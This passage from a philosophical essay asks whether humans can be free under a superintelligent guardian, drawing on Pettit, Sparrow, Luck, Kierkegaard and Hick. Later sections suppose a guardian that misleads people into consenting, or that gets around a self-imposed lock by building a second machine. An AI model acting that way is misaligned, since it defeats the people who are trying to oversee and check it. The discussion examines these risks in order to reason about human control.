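So whether a fenced town is a playground depends less on the fence than on whether the people inside drew the boundary, can find out what lies beyond it, and can move it or leave. If so, they have threshold competence inside and some control over the help at the edge, even though they aren't the guardian's equals. A guardian that could take that control back at any moment might still dominate them, but they would be much better off than the forty residents, who never had a say in anything.

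### Following a proof you could not find

People could have a real say over the boundary only if they understood what the superintelligence was doing well enough to object. Mathematics gives some idea of how they could understand that much without being its equals.

In late May 2026 an AI proved one of Paul Erdős's theorems, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton was delighted and saw the result as a landmark.

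A mathematician may be able to follow an AI's proof, and perhaps simplify it, even if she would never have thought of the approach herself. She can be worse than the AI at finding proofs without being helpless.

Checking an answer, such as a sudoku solution, is often much easier than finding it. People can also understand a proof to different degrees. If a proof-checking program such as Lean has verified a proof, someone can be confident that the theorem is true without following the argument, as long as a person has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Someone who follows the argument can also see why it works and where else it might apply. Simplifying it usually takes even more understanding.

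A colleague can test how well someone understands a proof by asking her to explain it in her own words and then questioning her about it. She could read out an AI-written script, but she would probably struggle with the questions. Many people who could never have found the proof without help could still pass.

Proofs are probably the easiest case, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof and can check each step no matter who found it. Nobody can prove that a new law will make people's lives better in thirty years. Even in mathematics, a superintelligence might find proofs too long or too strange for anyone to follow. The mathematicians who can follow hard proofs today learned their subject by struggling with problems. Students who always have the answer may learn less than they think, like the Turkish students who used a chatbot.

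How much people can follow also depends on the helper. Most theorems have more than one proof, and the first one an AI finds may not be the clearest. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand its work would keep looking for a proof they could follow, even after it knew the theorem was true.

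## Can people be free under a guardian they can never equal?

Someone who can follow a superintelligence's proof can judge whether the proof is right, but she still can't stop the superintelligence from doing something she thinks is wrong. If people will never match their guardian's abilities, they need some other way to constrain it, or they have to rely on its good will. Philip Pettit has argued for decades that nobody who relies on another's good will is free.

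### The doorkeeper

Sparrow builds on Pettit's fuller 1997 definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when nothing forces the interfering party to be guided by the other person's interests as that person sees them. A husband who carefully vets his wife's friends, purely for her good, acts arbitrarily if she has no way to overrule him.

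Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the idea with an image from Isaiah Berlin, who thought a person chooses freely when every option is an open door, including the doors she doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If a doorkeeper could shut any door whenever he liked, she gets through only because he lets her, even if he never shuts one.

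Berlin counted the doors a person never tries as part of their freedom, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Likewise, the forty residents' happiness with their rooms does not by itself make them free. Every door they try opens, but the guardian decides which doors stay open.

For Pettit, interference includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misleading someone about what the options are. A guardian much cleverer than its wards would find misleading them especially easy.

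People can be free without being equal in ability. They pass Pettit's *eyeball test* if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere with them, even if some are much richer than others. The baker passes the test with her physicist mother because her mother has no power to interfere with her.

Governments are a harder case, because a state strong enough to protect citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them. Pettit argues that citizens must control it together. They must be able to challenge its decisions in the courts, in the press and on the streets, and to vote its leaders out. Someone who loses out under a new law should have reason to think it was tough luck and not the work of people who were hostile or indifferent to her. So Pettit requires a check on the stronger party, and citizens can have that check without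 being the state's equals.

### Why Sparrow thinks kindness isn't enough

Sparrow argues that no such check could work on a superintelligence. Slightly condensed from Luck, who sets it out in numbered form, the argument is:

1. We should want to be free.
2. So we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices and we could not control whether it did.
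4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third step attracts most of the objections. One is that a friendly AI might interfere only when it was good for us. Sparrow replies that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Another is that it might first ask what we wanted and then carry it out, like a good civil service. Sparrow agrees that this would help, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason." A government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. Their power to stop it ultimately depends on their ability to overthrow it. Most people who worry about superintelligence assume it could defeat any such attempt.

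In a stronger reply, the AI never wants to harm us or to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case strains our ideas about freedom, but he still thinks we would be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. Only an AI that was *unable* to want this would leave us free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that an AI so limited would count as an agent. Fixing its motives could also backfire, since its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

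The doubt about agency is weak. Luck points out that most people can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

Sparrow also needs a sharper distinction than there is between an AI that never will turn against people and one that never could. He predicts that people would pander to a friendly superintelligence, much as dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. But people who knew it would never turn against them would have no reason to pander. In that extreme case, they could object only to their status. Realistically, they wouldn't be certain, so Sparrow's prediction seems right.

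*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reaches a conclusion about institutions close to Sparrow's. Republicans usually try to reform an institution that dominates people, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. The paper argues that this remedy "loses its target" if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. People would have to keep a practical capacity to override something that exceeds them in every relevant way, and Pettit didn't design his theory to explain how they could do that.

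Still, being cleverer than someone is different from having power over them. An army could crush almost any crowd of protesters, but a president who orders it to fire needs soldiers who will obey, clerks who will pay them and taxpayers who will fund the army. Citizens control governments partly because governments can't do without them. A superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Sparrow's third step becomes plausible when the guardian is far more able than its wards and also needs nothing from them.

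### Would the same argument rule out God?

Luck tests the argument on a being with even more power. He borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people couldn't control this interference, remove God from power or face God as equals. So if Sparrow is right, we should also want God not to exist, even if we believe that God does.

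Some people accept that. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many others had the same trouble with "cosmic authority." But anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God has to reject one of Sparrow's steps, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. He thinks we should want to be *optimally* rather than *maximally* free, which means having as much freedom as possible while leaving room for someone to dominate us for the right reasons.

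The parallel is imperfect because God in this argument is good by definition, while an AI would be good only if its developers had succeeded in making it so. Luck accepts this, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. He claims only that if it were, our loss of freedom wouldn't make it a bad thing.

He supports this with two possible futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, and people gradually become decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack.

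The second future is plainly better, but in it the AI protects the aliens from us. It acts like a police officer who stops a man from shooting his neighbor. Most of us approve of that officer but would be appalled if he also chose the man's job and diet. The story therefore supports a power to protect others from us, but has little bearing on a guardian who overrides us for our own good.

We also know from the story that the AI is right. People living through it would know only that a machine had blocked their plans and said it had good reasons, which a malicious machine would say too. Sparrow could agree that the second future is better and still hold that its people are unfree, because freedom isn't the only good. He even allows that we might in some circumstances have to agree to become AI's pets, as long as we see this as a threat and not a promise.

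### A childhood that never ends

Luck also argues from the example of ordinary families. As Gheaus argues, removing all of parents' dominating power would harm children more than it helped them. If parents are sometimes right to dominate their children, domination isn't always wrong.

Luck says that adults differ from children in ways that matter here, and that he isn't arguing that humanity is too immature to govern itself. The example therefore shows that domination can be permissible, but not that it would be permissible to dominate us.

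Part of Gheaus's argument also applies to a superintelligence, which would make even more decisions that nobody could check than parents do. Her point about intimacy doesn't apply, because adults don't need to be close to the system that manages their water supply.

A child's position also improves with time, whereas ours might not. At 25 she can tell her parents what they got wrong, stop visiting them, or raise her own children differently. Her parents know this while she is still young, and it restrains them a little in how they treat her. If childhood never ended, nobody could ever hold the parents to account.

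A guardian's power isn't wrong just because it is permanent. Sesha Kittay's carers will rightly have power over her all her life, because she can't make certain decisions at all. A competent adult can make those decisions, so someone else being cleverer doesn't justify the same power over them.

So the appeal to parenting works only for decisions that competent adults can't make. Some of these could be important. If a hostile AI designed a virus, people might have to let a friendly AI respond within minutes, with no time to debate it. This would justify giving the friendly AI emergency powers over viruses, but not letting it decide where people live. By Gheaus's own standard, the emergency powers would also have to be the least dominating ones that could do the job.

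### Kierkegaard on the power that sets free

Luck thinks a perfectly good God's domination might not be so bad. Kierkegaard went much further in an 1846 journal entry, claiming that only an all-powerful God can make another being completely free. "All finite power creates dependence," he wrote; "only omnipotence can create independence."

Muis (2016), in *Rethinking the creative power of God*, finds three reasons for this in the entry. The first is that making someone free takes greater power than forcing them to do something. The second is that a human being who frees another still has power over that person and acts partly out of self-love. The third is that only a being created out of nothing can be completely free.

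The second reason is that a benefactor can't step out of his position, however much he wants to. Suppose a man pays his nephew's university fees and promises to expect nothing in return. The nephew still thinks of his uncle when he wants to drop out, and the uncle still notices whether he gets a card at Christmas. Frawley's *The Doctrine of Creatio Ex Nihilo in the Thought of Søren Kierkegaard* quotes Kierkegaard's description of the person with power as "himself captive in having it."

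Kierkegaard thought that omnipotence, unlike the uncle, can give and then withdraw so completely that the receiver really is independent. God loses nothing by giving, because in Muis's reading God's power is different in kind from ours. People often assume that power among human beings is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one person gains, others lose, but this doesn't apply between God and a creature.

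People who are free in this sense still depend on God. Frawley notes that Kierkegaard also believed the world would turn to nothing if God stopped sustaining it for a single moment. The freedom God gives people is closer to self-direction than to self-sufficiency. They make their own choices and can even disobey.

Pettit's followers would say that a God who has withdrawn can always come back, so he is still a doorkeeper, and his creatures' freedom depends on his goodwill. But Kierkegaard asked whether a creature's will could really be its own, while Pettit asks whether anyone could override it.

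A superintelligence would be far more capable than the uncle, but it would still be finite. It would occupy land and use electricity, and if it set the tax rate, people would not. On Kierkegaard's view, it could therefore bind people but, unlike God, could not free them, however capable it became. As Frawley explains, the more power one person exerts over another, the more the other person's choices depend on it. A superintelligence could create more dependence than any human benefactor and would be no better able to withdraw.

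This conclusion depends on its theology, and two of the three reasons for it mean little to someone who doesn't believe in creation. The point about the captive benefactor doesn't rely on theology, but it rules out only *complete* independence. Parents and teachers don't make anyone completely free either, yet the people they raise can still do things like run a bakery. Kierkegaard himself believed that one person could help another to stand alone.

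Finite power isn't always zero-sum. A teacher who teaches a girl to read can still read, and a superintelligence could likewise share its knowledge without losing any. But it could share decisions only by giving them up. If it could still take them back, people would still depend on its good will.

### A creator who keeps a distance

The British philosopher of religion John Hick gave another account of how a vastly superior being might leave people room to be free. The account is part of his *theodicy*, an attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick*, he held that God allows evil and suffering so that people can develop virtue.

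Hick thought that if people had begun life in God's immediate presence, God's power and goodness would have overwhelmed them. They couldn't have come to love God freely, because they would have had no real alternative. So God created them immature and at what Hick called an *epistemic distance*. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) sets out his argument that the world is ambiguous and doesn't thrust God's existence on anyone. In this account, people grow through "uncompelled responses" to real temptations and dangers, and God could not produce the same growth by decree.

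*God and the problem of evil*, a critique by the philosopher Brian Earp, notes that Hick admits to making a value judgement here. Hick assumes that someone who chooses to do good is more valuable than someone whose creator programmed her to do only good. He can't prove this, just as Dewey can't prove his side of the disagreement with the hedonist.

The main objection is that the world contains far more suffering than growth requires, and that much of it falls on people who can't grow from it, such as a two-year-old who dies of malaria. Her parents may become more compassionate, but it would be monstrous to kill a child for that purpose, and it isn't obvious that allowing her death for that purpose is much better.

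A superintelligence that kept its distance would face the same objection. If it withheld a cure for malaria so that human scientists could have the satisfaction of finding one, children would die for the sake of other people's development. It could avoid the worst of this by curing malaria but leaving people to run their own schools and settle their own quarrels, much as a sensible parent lets a child risk falling off a bicycle but not off a roof.

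Hick's distance also depends on people being unsure that God is there. A hidden guardian might be good for growth, as Kierkegaard's hidden helper was, but nobody can challenge a power they don't know about. A visible guardian is easier to challenge, but people may stop trying to solve their own problems because they know it will rescue them, as Marjolin thought governments did under the Marshall Plan. A visible guardian still seems safer, because people can at least discuss whether they rely on it too much.

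### Promises

A superintelligence that people can't equal could perhaps bind itself. Theologians have discussed for centuries how God might do this. Muis describes a classical distinction between God's absolute power, which is the power to create this world or a different one, and his ordained power, which is what he can do given the world he has made. God limits his actions further by making promises and covenants with people.

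Muis argues that this need not make God less powerful. Anyone who acts rules out some other actions, so if that reduced a person's power, the most powerful person would be one who never acted.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that promises or covenants could limit God, whose power he called irresistible. He was just as blunt about human rulers, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" in *Leviathan* (1651).

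Believers can answer that a perfectly good God would keep his promises without being forced to. But people could rely on a superintelligence's promise only if they already knew that the superintelligence was benevolent, which is what they were trying to find out.

People can bind themselves by handing enforcement to someone else. A father who wants to be sure he never spends his daughter's savings can put them in a trust, and a bank and a court will then stop him. A superintelligence has no stronger institution to turn to. It could build a lock it couldn't open, but people would have to inspect the lock, and the superintelligence would be better than they are at spotting flaws. A proof that the lock was secure might help, since people can check proofs they couldn't have found themselves. But the proof would cover only the lock as described on paper, and the superintelligence might get around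 it by building a second machine.

Developers are best placed to enforce a commitment before the system becomes much more capable than they are. At that stage, they can still test the limits they build in and refuse to go further if those limits fail.

### Divided power

Republican thinkers have traditionally trusted divided power more than promises. According to Pettit, they took Rome as their model and rejected rule by any single person or body. The equivalent here would be Hinton's AI mothers, which are supposed to restrain any rogue among them, so enforcement would be left to the other machines.

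Pettit separates measures that *disarm* a government, such as checks and balances, from measures that *arm* the people, such as elections and the right to challenge decisions. AI mothers that watched one another would provide only the first kind, because people would still have no say in what the group decided. The machines might also reach agreements that nobody else could follow.

Having several guardians can give people leverage if they can switch between them, as the paralyzed lawyer can switch assistants. If a town could leave one AI for another, each AI that wanted towns would have a reason to treat the town as the town wished to be treated. The new guardian would also have to be strong enough to protect people from the old one, and Namibia had no such protector.

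### The right to refuse

A right of refusal, the simplest form of control over help, would protect people most directly. The guardian could propose anything, but it could not go ahead if people said no.

People could enforce it only if they held something the guardian needed. George Pullman's workers could strike because his factory couldn't build railway cars without them. The forty residents have nothing to withhold. For a superintelligence, the equivalent might be its electricity, its chips or a key that it needs to run. People who held these things would still have to keep the guardian from persuading them not to withhold them, and from finding a replacement. If the guardian misled them into consenting, it would be interfering in their choice by Pettit's standards.

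Refusal also has a price, because people will sometimes turn down good advice. Suppose a guardian makes 1,000 proposals, of which 990 are good and 10 are harmful. (These numbers are invented.) People recognize and refuse 6 of the harmful ones, but they also mistakenly refuse a tenth of the good ones, which is 99. Judged only by results, the right to refuse is worth having if

6 × harm of a bad proposal > 99 × benefit of a good one,

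so a bad proposal has to do at least 16.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. That could easily be true of rewriting a constitution and is unlikely to be true of bus timetables.

If the guardian also controls what people know, it may be able to make the harmful proposals look exactly like the good ones. People would then refuse a tenth of each kind, which is 1 harmful proposal and 99 good ones. They could do as well by refusing every tenth proposal without reading it. A right of refusal is therefore worth much more to people who have their own sources of information. The right may also be worth something apart from its results, at least to anyone who thinks running one's own life is good in itself.

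The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold note that people may refuse good proposals for bad reasons, a drawback the calculation leaves out. Human beings are tribal and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. An AI that copied our actual behavior would amplify our worst traits, so for safety we should want machines morally better than we are. But such machines would discourage some of what we now take for granted, such as favoring our own group. They might do it so well that we would live in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing the fences.

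Price and Vold accept that some lost freedoms shouldn't be mourned, such as the freedom to keep slaves or to send children to work in factories. They also think the trade-off has already begun on a small scale. An AI that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer and more efficient than the present system, but it would take some discretion away from senior doctors.

One way to limit the trade-off is to give people a right to refuse help for themselves, but no right to refuse restraints that protect others. A town could then reject a superintelligence's plan for the town's schools, but not its ban on attacking a neighboring town. The AI in Luck's second future could still save the aliens. Many cases would clearly belong to one category or the other.

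Some refusals affect other people. Parents who refuse a vaccine for their child are deciding for other families as well as their own. If the guardian decides which refusals endanger others, it can count almost any refusal as a danger, because nearly everything people do affects someone else. People would need to keep that decision for themselves, and they would sometimes get it wrong.
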